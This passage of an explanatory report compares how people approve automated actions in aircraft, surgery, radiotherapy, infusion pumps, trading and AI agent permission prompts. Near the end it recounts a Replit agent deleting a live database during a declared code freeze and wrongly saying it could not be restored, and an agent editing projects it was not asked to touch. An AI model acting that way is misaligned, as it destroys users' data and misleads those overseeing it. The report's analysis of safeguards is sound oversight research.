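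Evidence for delegation interfaces is still limited. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports three experiments in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, steering the robots from point to point, or combining the two. The results favoured the flexible interface, but Freedy and colleagues consider this only a partial validation because the game was relatively simple. They add that delegation might increase the operator's workload or slow task switching. Their own paper describes a design but does not test it.

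### Choosing a plan in the operating theatre and the radiotherapy room

In medicine, the supervisor often chooses among a few complete plans. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, stitches together the two ends of a cut intestine, a job that needs many evenly placed stitches in soft tissue that moves. Its cameras build a three-dimensional picture of the tissue, and its software calculates alternative plans for where the stitches should go. The surgeon selects a plan, and the robot carries it out. If the tissue shifts too far from its position in the picture, the software suggests replanning.

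Saeidi and colleagues tested STAR on pigs and on artificial tissue, and reported in 2022 that it stitched more consistently and accurately than expert surgeons working by hand or with a conventional surgical robot. This is evidence that the robot stitches well, but it is little evidence of how much the surgeon's choice of plan helps. To measure that, researchers would have to include some poor plans and count how many the surgeons rejected.

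Choices are better documented in online adaptive radiotherapy. Radiotherapy usually takes many sessions, and the bladder or bowel can change shape from one day to the next. At each session, staff take a new scan, software outlines the organs and the tumour, and staff correct the outlines. The system then calculates results for two plans. The *scheduled plan* is the original treatment applied to that day's anatomy, and the *adapted plan* is a new treatment optimised for it. Staff compare the doses each would deliver and choose one while the patient waits on the table.

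In a 2022 study, Byrne and colleagues evaluated one such system, Varian's Ethos, in 366 simulated and real sessions for prostate cancer. Staff preferred the adapted plan in 95% of sessions. The adapted plan met more treatment goals than the scheduled plan in 78% of sessions and the same number in 15%, so the staff's preference mostly agreed with the measurements. The whole process took 19 minutes on average.

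A choice that goes the same way 19 times in 20 could become a formality. It may still be worth keeping, because the scheduled plan gives staff something to compare with the adapted plan and a safe option if the adapted plan looks odd. However, the system scores both plans against the same outlines, so if an outline misses part of the tumour, both scores will be wrong and the adapted plan may look excellent. Checking the outlines is therefore at least as important as choosing between the plans. Staff corrected all but 11% of the outlines that the AI drew for the key neighbouring organs, although most of the corrections were minor.

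### Choices that an AI agent leaves to its user

Many AI agents write one plan and ask the user to accept it. Cocoa, a research tool for scientists, instead puts the plan in a shared document where the user and the agent can both work on it. A plan for a literature review might have steps for finding papers, grouping them by method and identifying gaps. The user can rewrite, add or delete steps and assign each one to themselves or to the agent. They can also run one step, correct its output and use the result to change later steps, so they make their choices gradually and with more information than they had at the start.

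Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa, the system they built, with a chat-based agent in a laboratory study with 16 researchers. Seven researchers also used Cocoa for their own work. People found it easier to steer the agent with Cocoa and found Cocoa no harder to use. These findings don't establish whether their literature reviews were better.

Cocoa relies on the user to know where the important choices are. But an agent working on a website may come across an unforeseen choice. Peng and colleagues observed a blind user who asked an agent for the cheapest sparkling water. Several products had the same price, and the agent picked one without mentioning that they differed in flavour and customer ratings. A sighted person watching the screen might have noticed the alternatives, but this user had no way of knowing there was a choice.

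Their agent, Morae, tries to recognise such moments by comparing the request with the page's content. If the request leaves a real choice open, Morae pauses and presents the options. If the user had asked for lemon flavour and only one product matched, it would not need to pause. In tests on real websites, blind and low-vision participants completed more tasks with Morae than with other agents, including OpenAI's Operator, and ended up with options that better matched their preferences.

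Deciding which choices belong to the user is hard. Asking about every detail tires the user, but an agent that asks too rarely makes decisions the user never hears about. A workable rule is to ask when the request does not settle the choice and the options differ in a way this user would probably care about. Because the agent may guess wrong about what the user cares about, it should also list the choices it made itself.

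### Does the first suggestion from an AI agent have the same pull?

The first suggestion people see probably also sways their choices when they supervise AI agents, but the evidence is indirect. None of these studies varied which option came first, or compared people who saw a suggestion with people who had to work out their own, as Layton and colleagues did. In the closest study, He and colleagues found misplaced trust in flawed plans, but participants saw only one plan per task, so the study could not test whether they would prefer the first of several.

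However, the circumstances that misled the pilots are common with agents. The proposal arrives before the user has thought about the problem, it looks complete, and working out an alternative takes effort. The pilots were also experts, while people often give agents work they could not easily do themselves. But asking an agent for a second plan takes seconds, whereas some pilots needed six attempts to draw a route they liked.

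Offering several plans would help only if they don't all share the same faults. Suppose each plan has an 80% chance of being sound. If their faults are independent, three plans give a 99% chance that at least one is sound. If all three come from the same model and would fail together because they rest on the same assumption, the chance is still 80%, though the user may feel safer for having compared them. It would be better to ask for plans that rest on different assumptions, much as Layton and colleagues wanted one route on each side of the storm.

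For an important decision, the user can also write down a rough answer before looking at the agent's. A shop owner choosing a new mailing service might note the two or three features they need and the most they would pay. The owner can then check the agent's recommendation against criteria they set without its help.

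## Starting an action in aircraft, robots and medical devices

A good design requires a pilot who has selected a route, or a surgeon who has selected a plan, to take a further step to start it. This lets people try out options without consequences and notice if they have selected the wrong one. They may also need to wait before starting, for instance until the surgeon has checked that nobody's hand is near the robot.

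In *Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software* (1986), Smith and Mosier recommend this separation even for ordinary menus. Pointing at an option should only mark it, and a second action should enter it. They accept that the extra action takes time, so the designer has to weigh convenience against how much a wrong entry matters and how easily the user can recover from it.

Requiring a separate step to start a selected action catches slips much better than mistakes. A *slip* is an action the person did not intend, such as touching the line below the right one. A *mistake* is an action they intended because they believed something false. Someone who slips will often notice when the wrong option lights up, but someone who is mistaken sees what they expected and confidently presses the start key. The pause before starting helps them only if they use it to check something that could prove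 them wrong.

### Controls that hold back the start

| Control | How it works | Slip it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute key | A choice stays provisional until the person presses a separate key | Touching or typing the wrong option | One more press each time, which soon becomes automatic |
| Arm-then-fire | One action makes the machine ready and a second triggers it | Knocking a single button by accident | Delay in an emergency, and a machine that may stay armed after everyone has forgotten it |
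| Hold-to-run button or pedal | The machine runs only while the person keeps pressing | Starting with a brief touch, or walking away from a running machine | A hand or foot is tied up, which is tiring and tempts people to wedge the control down |
| Three-position enabling switch | The machine can move only while the person holds the switch in its middle position | Clenching the hand in alarm, which a simple button would read as "go" | The same, plus some practice in holding the middle position |
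| Second person | A colleague has to agree before the start | One person's misreading or typing error | The colleague's time, and a risk that each relies on the other |
| Interlock | The machine cannot start until a sensor confirms a condition | Starting with a gate open or a part missing | A faulty sensor blocks legitimate work, and people learn to defeat it |

A manual defibrillator uses arm-then-fire. The operator sets the energy, presses one button to charge the device, and presses another to deliver the shock. If nobody presses the second button within a set time, the device discharges internally. Any armed state should expire like this, because a machine left armed needs only one press to fire.

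Unlike the other controls, the interlock works whether or not anyone is paying attention, so it is the strongest control for conditions a sensor can check. No sensor can detect whether the person has chosen the right patient or destination.

### Starting an industrial robot

The current international standard for factory robots, ISO 10218, combines several of these controls. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), which replaced a 2011 edition, has separate requirements for protection from unexpected start-up, the means of starting automatic operation, the enabling function and restarting after a stop. The document excludes medical robots, so surgical robots have to meet other standards.

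A technician who has to enter a robot's fenced area to correct the position of its gripper must first take the robot out of automatic mode. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the standard calls for a mode selector that locks in each position, for instance with a removable key, and allows only one mode per position. If the technician pockets the key, a colleague outside cannot switch the robot back to automatic. The standard also requires a single point of control, so no other panel should be able to start the robot while the technician is using the hand-held controller.

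To move the robot arm, the technician has to hold an enabling switch. ABB's manual chapter *Robot stopping functions* describes a three-position switch that permits motion only while the technician keeps it in the centre position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot. The third position is there because a frightened person, such as someone whose arm is about to be trapped, may clench their fist instead of letting go, which would keep the robot moving if the switch had only two positions. After a hard squeeze, the technician has to release the switch completely before it will work again, so relaxing the hand halfway cannot restart the motion.

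The enabling switch permits the robot to move but does not by itself start the movement. For manual movement at full speed, ABB also requires a hold-to-run button, which commands the motion, and the operator must keep both pressed.

When the work is done, the technician leaves and closes the gate. The Robot Report lists gate interlocks and light curtains among the protections that larger robots are likely to need. But a second technician could still be behind the robot when the gate closes. For this reason, ISO 13849-1, a standard on safety-related controls that the robot standard draws on, separates resetting from starting. Someone presses the reset button to confirm that the area is clear, and only then will the controller accept a start command. The button belongs outside the fence, where the person pressing it can see the whole area.

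Each of these steps is meant to prevent a plausible kind of injury. However, a standard records expert agreement, and its requirements do not show how many injuries each control prevents.

### Changing a route in the cockpit

On a Boeing airliner, the execute key separates choosing a route from flying it. A typical change goes as follows:

1. One pilot types the name of a waypoint. If several waypoints share the name, the computer lists them and the pilot picks one.
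2. The changed route appears on the map beside the active one.
3. The pilot checks that the new leg has a sensible direction and length and agrees with the chart and the controller's instructions.
4. The other pilot checks it too and agrees.
5. The first pilot presses the execute key.
6. Both watch that the aircraft turns the way they expected.

The computer enforces the second and fifth steps, because the aircraft will not follow the new route until someone presses the key. The third and fourth steps depend entirely on the crew.

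### The wrong beacon at Cali

On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 from Miami was descending at night towards Cali, through a long valley between mountain ranges, when it crashed. Four of the 163 people on board survived. Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official investigation, gives an unusually clear account of an execute key that worked as designed but did not prevent the crash.

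The first damaging change came about six minutes before the crash. The controller cleared the flight to Cali and asked the crew to report passing Tulua, a radio beacon at the start of the approach. The captain took this as permission to fly straight to Cali and entered a direct route. The computer then removed every waypoint in between, including Tulua. Aeronautica Civil found no evidence that either pilot noticed the removal until after they had passed Tulua.

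A minute later, the controller offered a more direct approach to a different runway. The captain accepted, although the aircraft was too high and the crew had not prepared for that approach. The new approach used a beacon called Rozo, close to the runway. The printed chart labelled this beacon "R", and one of the pilots typed R into the computer.

The computer listed 12 beacons with that identifier, nearest first, but Rozo was not among them. Another beacon, Romeo in Bogotá, had the same identifier, and the database rules did not allow two entries under one identifier in the same country. Rozo was therefore stored under its full name, and a pilot could find it only by typing all four letters. The crew did not know this. The investigators considered it logical to assume that the top item was the right one.

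The preview showed that something was wrong. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, a dashed white line pointed off the map to the east-northeast. According to the coordinates in the report, Rozo is about 31 nautical miles from Tulua, slightly west of south, while Romeo is about 132 nautical miles from Tulua, to the east-northeast. A pilot who had compared either the direction or the distance with the chart would have seen that the selected beacon could not be the one beside the runway.

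One of the pilots pressed the execute key anyway. The airline required a pilot to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before executing a route change, but this crew did neither. The aircraft turned left and flew east for about a minute, still descending. The pilots asked each other where they were and where they were heading. They kept looking for Tulua, and the display did not make clear that it was behind them. They then turned back towards Rozo and hit a mountain in their path, just under five minutes after the controller had offered the new runway.

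Aeronautica Civil attributes the missing check mainly to time pressure that the crew put on themselves, since they could have declined the new approach. But better discipline is a weak remedy. The captain had 13,000 flying hours and had been to Cali 13 times before. Over 95 percent of the airline's pilots had taken a course about a similar accident near Kathmandu, in which the crew kept working at the computer while flying towards high ground. The investigators concluded that warning crews about relying too much on automation is not enough.

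A more specific safeguard might have helped, such as a prompt to recheck any new leg that led sharply away from the destination, which the computer already had stored. Pilots sometimes have good reasons to turn away, but rarely enough that the prompt would stand out. Requiring the second pilot to press a key too would have added more work, because the rule would apply to every change. The second pilot, equally rushed, might also have pressed the key without looking.

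### What pilots notice when they give consent

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether pilots notice when a proposed action is wrong. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict, and the pilots could refuse the automation's proposal or step in. The experiment also examined the effects of time pressure and display design.

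There were two kinds of conflict. In some, the clearance itself contained incompatible goals. For example, it might require the aircraft to descend too steeply to slow down as ordered. In others, the clearance was sound but the automation carried it out incorrectly, for instance by removing a speed limit further along the route.

Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts and so let the proposed actions go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly poor at detecting conflicts caused by how the automation carried out the clearance, and were most likely to miss these when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute these failures to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

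It makes sense that pilots miss changes they did not ask for. A pilot who has asked for a lower altitude checks whether the altitude has changed, and if it has, nothing prompts them to check the speed. The unrequested deletion of the Tulua waypoint at Cali fits this pattern, since it came with the direct course the captain had asked for.

Because every descent contained a conflict, the experiment could not show how often pilots would reject a sound proposal. It probably also overstated their vigilance, since a pilot who has met problems in three descents has good reason to suspect the fourth, while almost every proposal in routine service is sound. Pilots' consent may therefore be less reliable in routine service than in the simulator.

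### How the Therac-25 made starting too easy

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. It could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

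In the original design, the operator set up the treatment in the room with the patient, then typed the same data again at a console outside. The computer allowed treatment only if the two sets matched, so the operator would have to make the same error twice for a wrong value to get through.

Operators complained that typing each value again took too long. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, explains that the manufacturer changed the software before it installed the first machine. Operators could now press the return key to copy the value already set in the treatment room, and complete the form with a quick series of returns. The screen still reported that the values matched, but the computer was comparing the treatment-room values with copies of those same values.

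In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. Leveson and Turner call this a common mistake, because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to get back down the form, all in less than the eight seconds the machine needed to set its magnets. A programming error made the software miss changes made during that time, so part of the machine was set for X-rays and part for electrons.

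The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose much lower than prescribed, although the patient had received a huge overdose. The software classed this as a "treatment pause", which let the operator continue by pressing P for "proceed". She pressed it, the machine fired again, and the patient died five months later.

Operators routinely pressed P to continue after a stop because the machine stopped often, most of its messages gave only an unexplained number, and the stops had never seemed to hurt anyone. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and investigating every stop would have left almost no time to treat patients. In Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the display read "no dose" after a stop, and an operator pressed P four times before the machine would no longer continue.

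Faulty software caused the overdoses, not the return key, and the manufacturer had removed the hardware interlocks that protected patients on an earlier model, the Therac-20. The Therac-20 contained the same programming error, but its interlocks shut the machine down, and the result was a blown fuse. Leveson and Turner call the interface a side issue, although they also use it to show that making software easier to use can make it less safe. The interface mattered because it had led operators to act out of habit at both points where they could have caught a fault. After the accidents, the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed the manufacturer's planned corrections and, as Leveson and Turner note, asked whether the backspace key could still act as a return.

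### Programming an infusion pump

Infusion pumps deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a steady rate. Hospitals use far more of them than radiation machines, and nurses program them many times a day. On a *smart pump*, the nurse picks the drug from a library the hospital has prepared, enters the patient's weight and the dose, checks the rate the pump calculates, and presses start.

Suppose the order is for 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the patient weighs 80 kg, and the bag contains 1.6 mg of the drug per millilitre. The patient needs 400 micrograms a minute, or 24 mg an hour, so the pump should run at 15 ml an hour. If the nurse types 50 instead of 5, the pump would run at 150 ml an hour.

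The library can stop such an error with two kinds of limit. At a *soft limit*, the pump shows a warning that the nurse can override. At a *hard limit*, it refuses to start until the nurse changes the dose. With a soft limit of 20 and a hard limit of 30, the pump would reject the 50. Hard limits are interlocks, while soft limits only ask for a second confirmation. (The lockout on a patient-controlled pain pump is another hard limit, set on time instead of dose.)

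Neither limit catches every error. If the nurse enters the weight as 176, in pounds instead of kilograms, the pump runs at 33 ml an hour and delivers more than twice the intended amount. The screen still shows a dose of 5 micrograms per kilogram, which is well within both limits.

In 2010, Trbovich and colleagues compared hard and soft limits in a simulated hospital ward. Nurses corrected about three-quarters of the planted doses that exceeded a hard limit on a smart pump, but under half of the same errors on a traditional pump with no limits. For doses that exceeded only a soft limit, the smart pump made no detectable difference. Soft limits are still useful because some patients need unusual doses, but a hospital should not rely on them to stop a dose that would be dangerous for anyone.

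Nurses can also avoid the limits by entering a rate directly, without choosing a drug from the library. In a 2005 trial with patients after heart surgery, Rothschild and colleagues found that about a quarter of infusions bypassed the library. Turning the warnings on did not significantly reduce serious medication errors, because bypassing the library was quicker than using it. The trial used early smart pumps, and later designs make the library harder to skip.

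Error rates in ordinary use depend heavily on what observers count. Schnock and colleagues watched 1,164 infusions in ten US hospitals and reported in 2017 that 60% involved at least one error. Many of these errors were missing labels or skipped library entries. Lyons and colleagues, who observed 2,008 infusions in 16 English hospitals for a 2018 study, counted departures from hospital policy separately. They found errors in 11.5% of infusions and such departures in 53%, so the two studies' findings are closer than their headline error rates. Only 1.1% of the English infusions involved a potentially harmful error. At that rate, a large hospital that starts 1,000 infusions a day would have about 11 such infusions daily.

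Some hospitals now send the order from the patient's electronic record straight to the pump. The nurse scans the patient's wristband, the bag and the pump. The drug, dose and rate then appear on the pump's screen, and the nurse checks them and presses start. This removes most of the typing, and with it the chance of entering the weight in pounds, as long as the record has the weight right. The nurse still starts the pump because only somebody at the bedside can see whether the tube runs to the right vein and whether the patient's condition has changed since the doctor wrote the order.

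However, the nurse now accepts values instead of entering them. Olson and Sarter warned about the same arrangement in aviation, where controllers would send clearances to the aircraft's computer as data for the pilots to accept. Nurses have to read a dose to type it, but they can start the pump without thinking about a dose that is already on the screen.

### Does a second person help?

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk drugs. Douglass and colleagues tested this practice in a randomised trial published in 2018, in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient using either a single check or a double-check. The researchers planted two errors. The first was a vial containing the wrong drug, which 54% noticed with a single check and everyone noticed with a double-check. The second was a dose that did not fit the patient's weight, which 9% caught with a single check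 and 33% with a double-check. The difference for the dose error could be due to chance because the groups were small.

The second nurse clearly helped catch the vial error, which could be found by reading the label. Finding the wrong dose required redoing the calculation, and two-thirds of the pairs missed it. A second person is more reliable for checking what is visible than for repeating a calculation.

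Everyday checks are probably weaker than those in a trial. In a study published in 2021, Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving medicines in an Australian children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses did one for more than nine in ten. But the second nurse worked independently in only 1% of cases. Nearly all the rest were what the researchers call *primed* checks, in which the first nurse tells the second what to expect, as in "that's 5 ml, isn't it?"

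These required checks had no detectable link with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a dose without having to. They may have looked harder because they already had a doubt, although the drugs and patients may also have differed. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about them. It does show that when a rule requires two people to check a dose, both can sign without making separate judgments, much as pressing the return key on the Therac-25 produced a second set of data identical to the first.

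### Rules for designing the start

1. **Give starting a control of its own.** The Therac-25 operator pressed return so often that it no longer marked a decision. Smith and Mosier advise a separate, labelled key for confirming a risky entry and warn against confirming by pressing some other key twice.
2. **Show the result in a form that makes the likely error look wrong.** "R" looked right at Cali, while "132 miles, east-northeast" would not have. A pump could show the weight in both kilograms and pounds.
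3. **Mark every change the person did not ask for.** Pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment were most likely to miss these, and at Cali one of them was the removal of Tulua.
4. **Keep the two sides of a check independent.** The second nurse should work out the dose before hearing the first nurse's answer, and software should not fill in a value that exists to be compared.
5. **Refuse what is never right, and warn sparingly about the rest.** Hard limits changed what nurses did and soft limits did not.
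6. **Make restarting after an unexplained stop harder than an ordinary start.** On the Therac-25, it took one key. The message should at least say what went wrong and what the operator has to check before continuing.
7. **Leave to an interlock whatever a sensor can verify, and keep it separate from the software that runs the action.** The same programming error injured patients on the Therac-25 and blew fuses on the Therac-20.
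8. **Put the start where the person can see what will happen.** This is why the reset button for a robot stands in view of the fenced area, and why a nurse starts the pump at the bedside.
9. **Make it easy to wait.** The crew at Cali could have circled at a safe height while they sorted out the approach. A system that asks for a decision under pressure should offer a safe way to postpone it, and show it beside the start key.

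These rules conflict to some extent, because each one that slows the start of an action gives people a reason to look for a shortcut, as the Therac-25's operators did when they asked for less typing. Designers should therefore delay only the few actions that could do serious harm, and a stop button should work at the first press.

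## Approving the actions of AI agents

Most AI agents ask for approval through permission prompts, where a single click selects and starts the action. Someone working with a programming agent may face a prompt every few seconds, while a pilot changes the route a few times on a flight.

### How much one answer covers

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but says it kept users from starting a large task and leaving it unattended. Users who want fewer prompts can make one answer apply to more actions.

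| Scope | What one answer covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | One command, message or purchase | The number of prompts |
| Per category | Every later action of the same type, after "don't ask again" | A later action may match the type but do far more damage |
| Per session | Everything the agent does until the session ends | The user gets no further chance to refuse |
| Rules set in advance | Whatever the rules allow or forbid | The user has to foresee what the agent will try |

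Other agents offer similar choices. Documentation from xAI, which makes the Grok models, describes three buttons: "Allow once", "Deny" and "Always allow", which can save a rule for matching actions. If the agent was working without the user, for instance on a scheduled task, an approval request expires after about ten minutes, so someone is less likely to approve an action based on out-of-date information.

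Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can do more than edit code. Their tasks include scheduling meetings and arranging travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and in December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune. OpenAI's launch page, quoted in Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026), says that while a user is busy elsewhere, a dot reads the connected apps with read-only tools and looks for ways to help. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) states that users can set Custom Rules and that a separate check takes place before a dot acts.

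Purchases have a stricter procedure. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says the wallet requires a security check for every purchase. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a token only after this approval. The token stands in for the card, so the agent never has the real number. The wallet also records what the user approved.

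The scan makes it hard for anyone else to approve a purchase. It is weaker evidence that the user read the total, because people scan their face or finger many times a day to unlock their phone. OpenAI first offered the wallet to US subscribers to its Pro plan and expects people eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. That would work much like the pain pump, with the limits replacing the scan.

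### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

A 97% approval rate does not prove that people approve carelessly. If 99 of every 100 proposed commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. To test whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to include a command they should refuse.

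In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time.

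Anthropic's replacement for most approval prompts, *auto mode*, blocked 89% of the same commands. In auto mode, a *classifier* (an AI system that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) checks each action before it runs. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

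The published figures show how often the testers and the classifier agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, the testers would have stopped only six commands that the classifier missed, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

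The test probably makes human review look somewhat worse than it is. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and someone guarding their company's database may read more carefully. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, and it does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test. That omission matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too wide for these objections to explain fully.

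Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise its rate of harmful actions even if they reviewed every prompt well.

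### What practitioners say about their decisions

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people who use these agents how they decide what to approve. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 software practitioners in five countries, two-thirds of whom used Claude Code. They then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Survey respondents and interviewees differed in how well they thought they understood their agents. In the survey, 73% claimed to fully understand what the agent does, while almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding. Several interviewees could follow the agent's output but not how it decided what to do or when to ask. The survey figure is probably too high, since people tend to overrate their understanding and 63% of respondents said they sometimes doubted that an agent was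 doing what it claimed.

| How respondents treat permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Are more willing to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
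| Are less willing to let the agent delete files | 69.2% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |

These answers describe a reasonable policy. People are relaxed about letting agents read or work in an isolated environment, but are careful when an action could do lasting damage or does not fit the task. But they apply this policy less and less. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver some code, said "I'm not going to read anything". Several practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed before designing Waypoint had approved plans with just as little scrutiny.

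The survey answers are self-reported, so they are better evidence of what people intend than of what they do. Nearly half of respondents say they read requests carefully, yet fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous request. The two groups are different, but it would be unwise to design a system that assumes the survey answers are accurate.

About 59% of respondents also said they would never let an agent see their email or other personal information, which a dot needs to notice a missing invoice, for example. The survey was mainly about programming agents, so people who sign up for a personal assistant may feel differently.

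### Habituation and the Citigroup trade

People respond less to a warning each time they see it, which is called *habituation*. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured it in two experiments, reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. In the first, they scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they looked at security warnings over five working days. Attention declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In the second, people installed apps on their phones for three weeks and received warnings about the permissions each app requested. By the end, they heeded the warnings much less. Another group saw warnings whose appearance kept changing, and their attention declined much less.

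Anthropic's test showed a similar decline within a single session. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers who got through that many prompts may have differed in other ways from those who saw few, for instance by working faster. Still, the decline is what one would expect from the experiments on warnings.

Changing the look of a prompt could slow habituation, but it would not help a user who can't tell what the command does. Combining many warnings into one prompt, so that the user has fewer prompts to answer, can be even worse than asking repeatedly, as a mistaken trade at Citigroup shows.

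On 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the figure into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value, creating a basket worth $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the overridable warnings in one step.

In May 2024, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. They found that the trader could override the pop-up without scrolling down to read it, and that the firm had no limit that would have rejected a basket of this size outright. Other limits, which nobody could override, stopped $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the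 order.

As with the infusion pumps, the firm's hard limits worked but its warnings did not. The warnings also weren't usefully ranked by importance. A single line giving the basket's total value might have exposed the mistake. Similarly, if an agent asks its user to approve 40 commands at once and one of them deletes a database, that command should have its own prompt.

### Enforced rules and mere instructions

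A user can tell an agent to ask before deleting anything, or set up the software so that a deletion cannot run without approval. The two may look identical for weeks because the model usually follows the instruction, but only the software setup blocks an unapproved deletion when the model doesn't.

Leth (2026), in *Claude Code rules, hooks and skills, and how I set mine up*, explains how rules and hooks work in one agent. Rules are plain English that the model reads alongside everything else in its working memory. Hooks can run code at fixed points, such as just before the agent uses a tool. A rule influences what the model decides to do, but a hook can stop the action regardless of that decision. Leth warns that an instruction put in the wrong place can end up as a rule that the model doesn't follow.

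In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the programming agent of the online coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent, in capital letters, to make no changes without his permission. The agent then ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also told him, incorrectly, that he could not restore the data.

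Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent's own explanation, that it had panicked, is poor evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account is true.

The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Lemkin complained afterwards that he had no way to enforce one on the platform. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan without risking their code. Separating the databases is the stronger remedy, because an agent without access to the live data can't delete it, however badly it misreads its instructions. Today's models follow instructions far better than those of mid-2025, but a rare failure still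 matters when an agent takes thousands of actions and one of them could destroy a company's records.

OpenAI's wallet enforces its approval rule in much the same way. The agent cannot charge the card until the user approves, because the payment token does not exist before then. This protection covers only purchases made through the wallet, so the user's other accounts need their own limits.

In auto mode, the software enforces the classifier's decision, so the agent cannot run a command that the classifier has blocked. But a model makes that decision, and in Anthropic's test it let through about one dangerous command in nine. Anthropic therefore adds "hard denies" for the worst actions, which the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. One example is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.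 The classifier still has to recognise the action, so withholding the agent's access to the secrets would be safer where the work allows it.

Refusing one command does not tell the agent what else is off limits. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking but carried on with the work. He could not tell whether its new approach still respected his refusals. Users often want the agent to look for an alternative, as when someone declines to share a password and the agent finds that it doesn't need one. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing a single action and ruling out the whole approach. The second choice would also need to be enforced, or it would be just another instruction for the model to interpret.

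Permission can also be wider than the user meant. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others as well. The agent broke no enforced rule. Granting access to a single folder would have prevented this.

### Would fewer prompts work better?

The case against asking people to approve every action is that they click through the prompts, so the prompts provide no oversight. The system still records their clicks as consent, which shifts the blame to them when something goes wrong. Operators of the Therac-25 had similarly learned to press "proceed" out of habit.

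Approval prompts can be useful even if they miss most dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053, and if a mistake takes ten hours to repair, catching even one in seven may be worth a few seconds per prompt. But the catch rate later in a session is about 5%, which is too low for prompts to be the main protection against serious harm.

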